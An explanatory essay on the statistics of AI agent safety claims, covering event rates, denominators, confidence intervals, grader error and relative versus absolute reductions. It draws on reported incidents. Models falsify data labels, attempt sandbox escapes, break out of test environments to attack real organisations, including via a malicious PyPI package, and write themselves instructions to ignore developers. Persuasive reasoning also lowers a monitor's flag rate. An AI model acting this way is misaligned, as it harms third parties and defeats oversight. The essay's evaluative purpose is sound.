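# How safety improvements in learning agents should be measured and reported

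## What a claim of improved safety is made of

Developers of AI agents, and the institutes that test them, usually report progress on safety by comparing how often the new and old versions of an agent do something harmful or forbidden. They express the reduction as a single figure, such as "90% fewer unsafe actions" or "a tenfold improvement". These figures appear in system cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model to describe its testing, and people rely on them when deciding whether to release, buy or regulate a system. Each figure is based on a count of fairly rare events. Epidemiologists have long counted the side effects of drugs in much the same way, and reliability engineers have counted the failures of machines, so most of the statistical methods that a safety claim needs already exist.

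A reader learns little from the claim "90% fewer unsafe actions" alone. It could describe a fall from 500 actions to 50 or from 10 to 1, and it omits what counted as unsafe, how many chances each version had to act unsafely, and how much the figure would vary if the test were repeated. Real claims take this form. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a model a task that normally requires search while the search tool is unavailable, and counts the final answers that don't disclose this. At maximum reasoning effort, the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed ten times as often as the new one, GPT-6 Astra. The sentence reporting this 90% reduction gives neither the failure rates nor the number of trials, so it is consistent with rates of 50% and 5%, or of 0.1% and 0.01%.

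### Events, trials and rates

A learning agent is a system that acts through a policy (a rule for choosing what to do next) learned from data or experience. Its developer may retrain it, and some agents keep learning while people use them. Examples include language-model agents that write code or browse the web, driverless cars, and reinforcement-learning systems, which learn by trial and error from a reward signal.

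An event is one occurrence, under a stated definition, of the unsafe behaviour or harm that the evaluator is counting. A trial is one opportunity for an event. It can be a prompt, a response, or an episode, which is a whole task from the instruction to the end of the agent's work. Exposure is the total opportunity for events, measured in trials when the opportunities are separate and otherwise in units such as hours, miles or users. The event rate is the number of events divided by exposure, and the baseline is the event rate of whatever the evaluator compares the agent with.

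In an invented example, a company tests two versions of a coding agent on 10,000 episodes each. Version A takes 30 unauthorised actions and version B takes 3, never more than one in an episode. The event is an unauthorised action, the trial is an episode, and the event rates are 0.3% for A (the baseline) and 0.03% for B. B's rate is a tenth of A's, so the company can report "90% fewer" unauthorised actions.

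Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate, such as the 0.03% for version B, depends on the model together with the procedure for provoking harm, the scoring rule, the threat the evaluator has in mind and the way the evaluator samples trials. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same. The effect can be large, as in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra on difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges, which OpenAI summarises in the system card. When the instructions did not mention whether internet access was in bounds, Astra took malicious actions outside the scope of the challenge in 60 of 499 samples. When the instructions ruled the internet out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500, about one-thirtieth of the rate. Comparing the harm rates of versions A and B is therefore a comparison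 between agents only if the rest of the set-up is the same for both.

### The four numbers

A comparison needs at least the number of events and the exposure for each version, such as 30 in 10,000 and 3 in 10,000. Without the exposures, the counts can be badly misleading. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, gave both OpenAI models a simulated research task in which they could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol, the older model, in 36 of 100. The rates are 0.17% and 36%, so Sol falsified labels roughly 200 times as often. The counts alone would suggest a reduction of only about half.

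Without the event counts, a reader cannot tell how sensitive a percentage is to a single event. If version B had taken 4 unauthorised actions instead of 3, the reduction would have been about 87% instead of 90%. If the counts had been 10 and 1, one more event in version B would have cut the reduction to 80%, while with counts of 300 and 30 it would have stayed at about 90%.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra also included a claim with all four numbers. The shorter document, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), says Astra received "roughly half as many flags" for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks. The longer system card gives 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol on the same 54,218 tasks, or 53% fewer. According to the card, OpenAI took past internal coding tasks, kept the earlier conversation fixed, and had each model produce a new final turn. An automated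 monitor then graded that turn for severity from 0 to 4. The card counts flags at severity 3 or above, where 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Readers can therefore check the arithmetic and see that a flag from a monitor is not quite the same as a misaligned action, although the card reports "53% fewer" of both.

### From a count to an underlying rate

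Version B's 3 events in 10,000 episodes came from one test. If the company repeated the test on new episodes, it might see 1 event or 5, even with the same agent. Drawing any conclusion about the underlying rate requires a model of how counts vary around it.

The binomial model suits separate trials. It assumes that every trial has the same chance $p$ of containing an event, and that the outcome of one trial has no influence on another. The probability of exactly $k$ events in $n$ trials is then

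$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Here $p^k$ is the chance that $k$ particular trials all contain an event, $(1-p)^{n-k}$ is the chance that all the others do not, and $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose those $k$ trials. Suppose B's true rate is 3 per 10,000. Then a test of 10,000 episodes shows exactly 3 events only 22% of the time, none 5% of the time, and 6 or more about 8% of the time. The statistician Graves (2025) gives a medical example. If a side effect occurs in 1% of patients, a study of 100 patients has a 36.6% chance of including no cases.

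A driverless car does not have trials in this sense. It drives for some number of miles, and a collision can happen at any point along the way. For continuous exposure the usual choice is the Poisson model, which assumes that events arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate. If that rate implies $\mu$ events over the whole exposure, then

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!},$$

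where $e$ is about 2.718 and $k!$ means $k \times (k-1) \times \dots \times 1$.

For rare events, the binomial and Poisson models give almost the same answers. If we divide the miles into $n$ stretches, each too short to hold more than one collision, then each stretch is a trial with a tiny chance of an event, and the binomial model applies with $p = \mu/n$. The chance of no events at all is $(1-\mu/n)^n$, which approaches $e^{-\mu}$, the Poisson probability of no events, as $n$ grows. The models differ noticeably only when events are common, as the first row below shows. All three rows have an expected count of 3.

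| Model | Chance of 0 events | Chance of exactly 3 | Chance of more than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial, 10 trials at 30% | 2.8% | 26.7% | impossible |
| Binomial, 10,000 trials at 0.03% | 4.98% | 22.4% | 0.03% |
| Poisson, 3 events expected | 4.98% | 22.4% | 0.03% |

### What a confidence interval says

An observed rate such as 0.03% is a point estimate, a single best figure with no indication of how far off it might be. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), AI safety benchmarks typically report only point estimates. The standard remedy is to report a confidence interval with the estimate.

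One way to build an interval is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, method, which uses the binomial model to find the true rates at which the observed count would become surprising. Version B had 3 events. If its true rate were 8.8 per 10,000, a test would show 3 or fewer events only 2.5% of the time. If the rate were 0.6 per 10,000, a test would show 3 or more only 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval for B therefore runs from 0.6 to 8.8 per 10,000. The same method gives version A an interval of about 20 to 43. A's upper limit is roughly twice its lower limit, while B's is about fourteen times its lower limit, so in proportion the company knows the safer version's rate much less precisely.

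The textbook shortcut of taking the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors is unreliable with so few events. For 3 events, it gives a range from slightly below zero to 6.4 per 10,000, but a rate cannot be negative. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, therefore uses Wilson intervals, which are a little narrower than exact ones but remain reliable near zero. For version B, the Wilson interval is 1.0 to 8.8 per 10,000.

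The "95%" describes how the method performs over many studies. According to the engineering statistics handbook of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, if people sampled the same population many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. It does not mean that B's true rate has a 95% probability of lying between 0.6 and 8.8, which is a common misreading. American Laboratory's *Statistics in the Laboratory* makes the same correction for laboratory measurements. The interval also doesn't allow for a grader that missed half the events, because the calculation assumes the count of 3 is correct.

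An interval can also be for either of two true rates. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its guidance on AI evaluation statistics, distinguishes a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Applied to safety, this means version B has one event rate on these 10,000 tasks and another on all similar tasks. The interval for all similar tasks is generally wider, because it also accounts for chance in which tasks were included in the test.

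Someone deciding whether to release version B mostly wants to know how high its rate could be, so a one-sided bound is suitable. It puts the whole 5% of permitted error at the top, while a two-sided interval splits it between the ends. For B, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is 7.8 per 10,000, compared with 8.8 at the top of the two-sided interval. The one-sided figure is 12% lower for the same data and stated confidence, so it matters that a developer states which kind it is using, and preferably chooses before seeing the result.

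*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) gives a small example of doing this properly. Its evaluation method raised no false alarms on 20 components. The paper reports a one-sided upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate (with no events in $n$ trials, the limit is close to $3/n$) and compares it with a tolerance of 20% set beforehand. It also says that the limit holds for that way of sampling and may not hold for kinds of component that the test did not include.

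### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian interval, called a credible interval, does support the statement people want to make, that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in a certain range. It requires a prior, which describes how plausible each possible rate is before the test. The data then reweight those plausibilities, and the interval contains 95% of the resulting probability. *Don’t Pass@𝑘* recommends this approach for ranking language models and tests it on mathematics-competition problems.

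The less data there is, the more the prior matters. If the company treats every rate as equally plausible beforehand, version B's 95% credible interval is 1.1 to 8.8 per 10,000, close to the confidence interval. If it instead expects B to resemble A, and gives that expectation the weight of 1,000 episodes with 3 events, the interval becomes roughly 2 to 11 per 10,000. With so few events, even a fairly modest prior changes the interval noticeably, so two honest analysts can disagree.

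Kaur uses a simpler form of the same reasoning, multiplying the prior odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give the result. If A's rate is exactly 30 per 10,000, a true reduction of 90% would give B a rate of 3 per 10,000, and a reduction of 80% would give it a rate of 6. Three events are about 2.5 times as likely under the lower rate. Someone who started at even odds would therefore end at about 5 to 2 in favour of 90%, which is some evidence for that figure but hardly enough to report it without qualification.

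### The assumptions behind the calculation

Kaur lists three requirements for applying a test result to behaviour in use: a large enough sample, test inputs that represent real ones, and robustness beyond the particular inputs tested. Intervals account only for sample size. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies statistical guarantees about what an agent can do within a limited number of attempts. It warns that these guarantees hold only under stated assumptions that audits do not test, and that changing the assumptions can substantially change a guarantee.

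Every figure above for versions A and B rests on four assumptions, and each of them can fail:

1. The definition of the event is fixed. The same behaviour counts as an event for both versions, and the grader applies the same standard to each. OpenAI cautions that scores from its older system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change.
2. The trials are independent. Once the event rate is known, an unauthorised action in one episode makes an unauthorised action in another neither more nor less likely.
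3. The rate is constant. The agent has the same average chance of an event at the end of the test as at the beginning. Tasks may differ in how risky they are, provided that the evaluator draws them at random from one pool.
4. The test conditions resemble use. The agent meets the same kinds of task, user and safeguard in the test as it will afterwards, and behaves the same way in both. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness of being under evaluation in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting, and concluded, partly for this reason and partly because it had only three days for testing, that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

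## Counting events and choosing the denominator

A developer counting unsafe actions first has to decide how far an action must go to count. An agent can plan to break into a computer system, try to, succeed, and then do damage, and each stage is rarer than the one before it. A developer that counts damage will report a lower rate than one that counts attempts, even if their agents behave identically.

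The choice of event can also affect which agent looks safer. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published tests of eight models in simulated settings. One was a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. The event was a severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Claude Sonnet 5 took such an action in 12% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Another set of tasks tempted the agent to leave its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which it works. The event there was a concrete attempt to cross the boundary, which Sonnet 5 made in 26% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0%. The tasks also differed, so the definition of the event may not explain the whole reversal, but a headline about "unsafe behaviour in simulated tests" could favour either model, depending on which result it used.

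Counting attempted break-ins gives more data than counting only completed ones. Whether a break-in succeeds may also depend on something outside the agent, such as a weak password, so a count of completed break-ins partly reflects how secure the targets are. But many attempts would never have hurt anyone, so a reader who cares about harm needs both counts.

Whether a near miss counts as an event depends on how the event is defined. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), models used various sandbox misconfigurations during internal tests but did not compromise any outside system. The count is zero if an event means compromising an outside system, and several if it means using an unintended opening.

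Severity levels help only if different graders apply them in the same way. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, scores incidents for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the behaviour. Inconsistent criteria are an older problem in medicine. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, note that one study may diagnose low potassium at 3.0 millimoles per litre and another at 3.5. A patient at 3.2 would then count as having an adverse effect only in the second study.

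A single severity cut-off can also hide an increase in the worst events. Suppose an old agent has 90 events at severity 3 and 5 at severity 4, and a new one has 45 and 10. The count at "severity 3 or above" falls from 95 to 55, or 42%, even though the number of severity 4 events doubles.

### The unit of exposure

The choice of denominator matters just as much. In a hypothetical month, agent X causes 20 events and agent Y causes 40. Each completes 10,000 episodes, but they work differently and have different customers. A tool call is one use of an outside program, such as a search or a file edit.

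| Unit of exposure | X's total | Y's total | X's events per 10,000 units | Y's events per 10,000 units | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20 | 40 | X |
| Response | 30,000 | 20,000 | 6.7 | 20 | X |
| Tool call | 100,000 | 500,000 | 2.0 | 0.8 | Y |
| Hour | 1,000 | 1,500 | 200 | 267 | X |
| User | 500 | 2,000 | 400 | 200 | Y |

All five rows describe the same 60 events. Y has a low rate per tool call because it splits each task into 50 steps, while X takes 10. Its developer could lower that rate further by making Y check its files more often, which wouldn't prevent any harmful actions. Y has a low rate per user because each of its customers gives it 5 episodes a month, while X's customers give it 20. A customer could use the per-user rate to estimate how likely something is to go wrong this month, but the rate would rise if customers simply gave the agent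 more work.

Hours are a suitable denominator for driverless cars and agents that run continuously, but they penalise speed, because an agent that finishes twice as many tasks in an hour has twice as many chances to do harm. For comparing two agents, the most useful denominator is usually the work both would have to do, which here is the episode. Episodes are a poor denominator if one agent's are much longer or harder than the other's.

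### When the grader makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the counts are correct. In practice, the grader is often another model, and it produces both false positives and false negatives. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for a tool that reviews agents' reasoning and actions, warns that the tool can miss problems or flag legitimate activity.

Two numbers describe these mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the grader flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean trials that it flags. Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and a 0.5% false-positive rate grades 100,000 trials.

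| True event rate | Real events | Real events flagged | Clean trials flagged | All flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | about 500 | about 590 | 15% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 45 | about 500 | about 545 | 8% |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0% |

At a true rate of 0.1%, the grader flags about 0.59% of trials, nearly six times the true rate. If the developer then halves the true rate, the flagged rate falls by only about 8%. The grader would flag even a perfect agent 500 times, so it can show a reduction of at most about 15%.

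The Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, works backwards from the flags. Write $p$ for the true event rate, $f$ for the flagged rate, $s$ for sensitivity and $q$ for the false-positive rate. Flags come from real events and from clean trials, so

$$f = s\,p + q\,(1-p), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p = \frac{f-q}{s-q}.$$

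With $f = 0.5895\%$, the formula gives $0.0895\% / 0.895$, which is the right answer of 0.1%.

The corrected event rate depends on a small difference between two larger numbers, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate can make it badly wrong. If the false-positive rate is 0.5% but the developer believes it is 0.4%, the corrected event rate is 0.21% instead of 0.10%. If the developer believes it is 0.6%, the corrected event rate is slightly below zero, which is impossible. An error in sensitivity matters much less, since mistaking 90% for 80% moves the corrected event rate only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

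Measuring the false-positive rate precisely enough takes a lot of human checking. If people check 2,000 clean trials and find 10 false flags, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.24% to 0.92%, which is too wide to be useful here. Estimating the rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 76,000 checked trials. Even if the grader's error rates were known exactly, chance variation in the 590 flags would leave the estimate of 100 real events uncertain by about 53 either way, compared with about 20 for a perfect grader.

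It takes less work to have people read every flag. Careful readers would discard the 500 false flags and keep the 90 real ones, and dividing 90 by the sensitivity of 90% gives an estimate of 100 events. This estimate depends on the sensitivity figure, which is hard to check because only about 10 of the 99,410 unflagged trials contain an event. A random check of 1,000 of them would probably find none. Readers also make mistakes. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives.

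A comparison between two agents is also flawed if the grader treats them differently. Anthropic gave one of its monitors the record of a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real computer systems. The record included written reasoning in which the model claimed that everything was simulated, and the monitor flagged only around 1% of its actions. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A new version could therefore have a much lower flag rate merely because its reasoning was more persuasive. Graders can also be inconsistent about a single behaviour. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that got around a government website's access controls to download hospital data. An automated grader marked some of the resulting responses correct and others incorrect.

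False positives can make a new agent's improvement look smaller than it is. In OpenAI's simulation with past coding tasks, flags fell by 53%, from 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 34 for GPT-6 Astra. If 27 of each model's flags were false, a false-positive rate of only 0.05%, real events would have fallen by 85%, from 46 to 7.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

Nearly all of these choices matter in a count that Anthropic carried out in July 2026. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began to search its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs (episodes, in the terms used here) in which Claude could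 have obtained internet access, and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

In all three, Claude was attempting a capture-the-flag challenge, an exercise in breaking into a machine to retrieve hidden information. Irregular, an outside company, supplied the test environments. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

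- Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs of one scenario, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5, in one run, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and 15 real systems ran it. The model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.
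- An internal research model, in one run, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is 2.1 per 100,000, and six affected runs is 4.3 per 100,000. Counting the systems that ran the malicious package would raise the rate again. The rate of affected runs is at least consistent, since it divides runs by runs. An incident includes all the runs that hit one organisation, so a better denominator for incidents would be the number of scenarios, which the July post does not give. If Anthropic had repeated the Opus 4.7 scenario many more times, the number of affected runs would probably have multiplied while the number of incidents stayed at three. But four of the six affected runs shared a scenario and a mistaken target, so the six are not separate pieces of evidence.

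The right denominator is less clear. Epidemiologists divide by the population at risk, meaning the people who could develop the condition. Anthropic counted only runs that might have reached the internet, but an incident also required the model to look beyond its assigned target, which models seem to have done when they were stuck. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic later studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking the intended target before it found the real company. A run in which the model solved the challenge quickly, or stopped after 1,000 actions, would not have reached that point. If, hypothetically, only 5,000 of the runs had both an open connection and a stuck model, the rate would be 120 per 100,000, or 28 times higher.

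Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise puts every run in that position, because the challenge has no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Anthropic cautions that this is probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because an automated auditor was trying to bring out bad behaviour. It is also unsure how often such conditions arise in use. The 82% figure describes what one model does in a tempting situation, so it is consistent with the rate of 4.3 per 100,000, which mostly reflects how rare such situations were.

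The July count was incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable, tried to abandon the task, and found that the command for doing so didn't work. It then broke into a third party's machine. This brought the total to four incidents across seven runs. Counting the new incident in the numerator means the missed runs must be added to the denominator, so reporting 7 in 141,006 would be wrong.

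Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity and from reinforcement-learning environments. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Seven in 481 million is 0.0015 per 100,000, nearly 3,000 times lower than the July figure. The rate fell because the new transcripts enlarged the denominator, not because behaviour became safer. Most of the new transcripts probably offered no route to the internet.

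The wider scan is reassuring, but less so than its size suggests. It found all four known incidents again, but a scan with only a 47% chance of catching each such incident would still find all four about once in 20 attempts. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it built the scan, so other kinds of incident may be harder to catch.

On July 20 Anthropic's incident count was still zero. It had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts, and the first two affected organisations it reached had noticed nothing. Loke and colleagues report a similar effect in drug research, where active surveillance and checklists find substantially more adverse events than passive methods. Human drivers also leave many minor crashes unreported. A developer that searches thoroughly can therefore look worse than one that barely searches. Disclosure laws don't remove this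 advantage. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that the duty to report begins only when a company knows about an incident. An incident count needs an accompanying description of the search, including which records it covered and how many known or planted events it caught.

### Incident lists without exposure

Anthropic's figures have a denominator, even if it is debatable. OpenAI had published 19 incidents of agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026, but no denominator for them. Forlini reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. To tell whether the agents behaved better after June, we would need to know how many runs took place each month and how closely OpenAI examined them. The delay also makes recent months look safe on any such list, because nobody has yet found their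 incidents.

A list of incidents also grows when people search harder. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a process in which any OpenAI employee may flag a suspected case for review, so more alert employees would raise the count for the same agents. Outsiders can also add to the total by searching for incidents. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported one such search in September.

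The unit being counted also varies. One of OpenAI's incidents covers 27 separate summaries in which a model had written itself instructions to ignore developers' messages. By September 26, the company had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). A newspaper could correctly report either 19 or 100.

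METR's catalogue shows how selection can distort comparisons between companies. Of its 44 incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. These counts don't show whose agents are more dangerous, because METR could include only public incidents that a company had described in enough detail. Another 18 come from METR's own tests, where it picked the most interesting of over 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Lists like these are good evidence that a kind of failure can happen, and they give a minimum for how many times it has, but they can't show whether the rate went up or down.

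### A denominator that changes with accuracy

Some published rates have a denominator that depends on how well the agent performs. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge from a firm that compares AI models. Its "hallucination rate" is not the share of questions that a model answers wrongly. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define it,

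$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a},$$

where $i$ is the number of incorrect answers, $p$ the number of partial answers and $a$ the number of questions that the model declined. Correct answers don't appear at all. The rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it fails to give the right answer.

The choice of denominator can make the same improvement in a model's knowledge look harmful, neutral or beneficial. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and declines 40. If its hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, that rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. Its developer then teaches it the answers to 30 of the questions it used to decline. It now has 80 correct, 10 incorrect and 10 declined, so its hallucination rate rises to 50%. Incorrect answers remain at 10% of all questions and fall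 from 17% to 11% of the answers given.

The October 2026 results show how much an error rate can depend on its denominator. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score (percentage correct minus percentage incorrect) of 46, so it answered about 22% of questions incorrectly. That implies a hallucination rate of about 69%, because the rate counts only the questions it did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, so it answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. Gemini did better on both measures, but a reader who took 69% as the share of all questions that Claude answered incorrectly would overstate that share by a factor of about three.

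The denominator also differs between very accurate models. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second only to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on this test. Each model's hallucination rate covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly, which are probably the harder ones and may differ from those another model failed. The conditional rate is still useful because it indicates how far to trust a model at the edge of its knowledge. It is also fairly insensitive to easy questions, since it excludes any that the model answered correctly. Most net scores, by contrast, fell when Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish models.

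On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it revised its own published hallucination rate for the model from 4.2% to 2%, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026). These revisions raised the implied improvement of Astra over Sol from 66% to 79%.

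## Relative reductions, absolute differences and total harm

Once a developer has two event rates, it must choose how to compare them. Epidemiologists mostly use five measures, and the same two rates can look impressive on one and trivial on another. The table applies all five to versions A and B of the coding agent, which took unauthorised actions in 30 and 3 of 10,000 episodes respectively. In the formulas, $r_A$ is the baseline rate of 0.3% and $r_B$ is the new rate of 0.03%.

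| Measure | Formula | Value for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate ratio | $r_B / r_A$ | 0.1 |
| Relative reduction | $1 - r_B / r_A$ | 90% |
| Absolute reduction | $r_A - r_B$ | 0.27 percentage points |
| Number needed to treat | $1 / (r_A - r_B)$ | 370 episodes |
| Odds ratio | $\dfrac{r_B / (1 - r_B)}{r_A / (1 - r_A)}$ | 0.0997 |

The number needed to treat is a medical term for how many patients must take a drug to prevent one bad outcome on average. Here, a customer would need to move 370 episodes from version A to version B to avoid one unauthorised action on average.

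Absolute reductions need the words "percentage points", because "0.27% fewer" sounds like a relative reduction. Even specialists sometimes leave these words out. In a University at Buffalo announcement (2011), the epidemiologist Elie Akl describes a drug that lowers the risk of stroke from 2% to 1%, and calls this either a 50% reduction or a reduction of "one percent". Someone who took the second figure as relative would think the risk had fallen from 2% to 1.98%.

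A relative change also depends on whether the evaluator counts failures or successes. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's models tried to rediscover 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3%, which Pogorelec gives as a 10.2% relative increase. The share missed fell from 18.7% to 10.4%, a 44% relative reduction. The absolute difference is 8.3 percentage points either way. Similarly, version B has 90% fewer unsafe episodes than A but only 0.27% more safe ones.

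### When odds ratios exaggerate

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a rate of 20% means odds of 0.25. Researchers often report odds ratios because logistic regression, a standard method of adjusting for differences between groups, produces them. Odds ratios also avoid the problem with failures and successes, since swapping the two inverts the ratio. In the vulnerability test, the odds ratio is about 2 for finding a flaw and about 1/2 for missing one.

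For rare events the odds are almost equal to the rate, so A and B have an odds ratio of 0.0997 and a rate ratio of 0.1. For common events the odds ratio is further from 1 than the rate ratio, which makes the change look larger. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The rate fell by 60%, while the odds fell by 89%, from 4.6 to 0.49. If a developer left out the word "odds", readers could mistake the 89% for the fall in the rate.

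Medical journals print many odds ratios that readers could misinterpret in this way. Stang and Rothman (2023), in *Statistical inference and effect measures in abstracts of randomized controlled trials, 1975–2021*, found a trial in which the outcome occurred in 95% of one group and 68% of the other. The trial reported an odds ratio of 9.3, but the risk ratio (a rate ratio calculated from the share of patients affected) was only 1.4. They also cite an analysis of trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which the odds ratio overstated the risk ratio in 62% of the cases where both were available. They advise that the risk be no higher than 10% in either group to keep the error below about 10%. Tests that deliberately tempt an agent to misbehave often produce rates above 10%.

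### One percentage, five baselines

In this table the relative reduction is always 90%, and only the baseline changes.

| Baseline | New rate | Absolute reduction (percentage points) | Events avoided per million episodes | Episodes per event avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 27 | 270,000 | 3.7 |
| 3% | 0.3% | 2.7 | 27,000 | 37 |
| 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.27 | 2,700 | 370 |
| 0.03% | 0.003% | 0.027 | 270 | 3,700 |
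| 0.003% | 0.0003% | 0.0027 | 27 | 37,000 |

The differences between rows matter whenever the improvement has a drawback. Suppose the new version's safeguards also make it wrongly refuse 1 in every 200 legitimate tasks. At a baseline of 30%, the company prevents 54 unauthorised actions for each legitimate task it loses. At a baseline of 0.003%, it loses about 185 legitimate tasks for each unauthorised action it prevents. Although "90% fewer" describes both cases, the company might reasonably accept the safeguards in the first and reject them in the second.

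Absolute rates also let readers check the relative reduction. The Center for Health Journalism's *Reporting the findings* (2017) praises a news story about aspirin for giving both. The story reported serious cardiovascular events in 0.51% of people taking aspirin and 0.57% of those not taking it, "a 20 percent relative reduction". But a fall from 0.57% to 0.51% is a reduction of about 11%. The story also reported that serious bleeding rose from 0.07% to 0.10%. So for every 10,000 people, aspirin prevented about 6 cardiovascular events and caused about 3 serious bleeds, a trade-off that is hard to see from relative changes alone.

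### When an absolute difference hides a large gain

Absolute differences can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a safeguard lowers the yearly chance that an agent causes a disaster killing a million people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The absolute reduction is only 0.009 percentage points, and the number needed to treat is about 11,000 years. But expected deaths, meaning the probability multiplied by the number killed, fall from 100 a year to 10. A regulator who saw only the absolute reduction might wrongly conclude that the safeguard was not worth having.

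An absolute reduction can also look small because the unit of exposure is small. In the last row of the table above, the reduction is 0.0027 percentage points per episode. If customers run 20 million episodes a month, that is 540 fewer unauthorised actions each month.

The four break-ins described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had serious consequences, but eliminating all of them would have been an absolute reduction of less than 1 per 100 million transcripts.

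### Rate, exposure and severity

Neither kind of reduction is enough to tell whether total harm has gone up or down, because both leave out how much people use the agent. Suppose customers run version A for 1 million episodes a month. Version B is safer and can do more, so they run it for 20 million. The expected number of unauthorised actions is the rate times the exposure:

- Version A: 0.3% of 1 million, or 3,000 a month.
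- Version B: 0.03% of 20 million, or 6,000 a month.

If the rate of harm per use falls by 90% while use grows twentyfold, total harm doubles. With a rate ratio of 0.1, total harm rises whenever use grows more than tenfold.

Whether version B has made things worse depends on what would otherwise have happened to the extra 19 million tasks. If customers would have given them all to version A, there would have been 60,000 unauthorised actions in total, and B prevents 54,000 of them. If the tasks would have gone undone, B adds 3,000. If people would have done them, the answer depends on how often people cause the same kind of harm.

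Events also differ in how much damage they do. A rough measure of total harm is

$$H = r \times E \times s,$$

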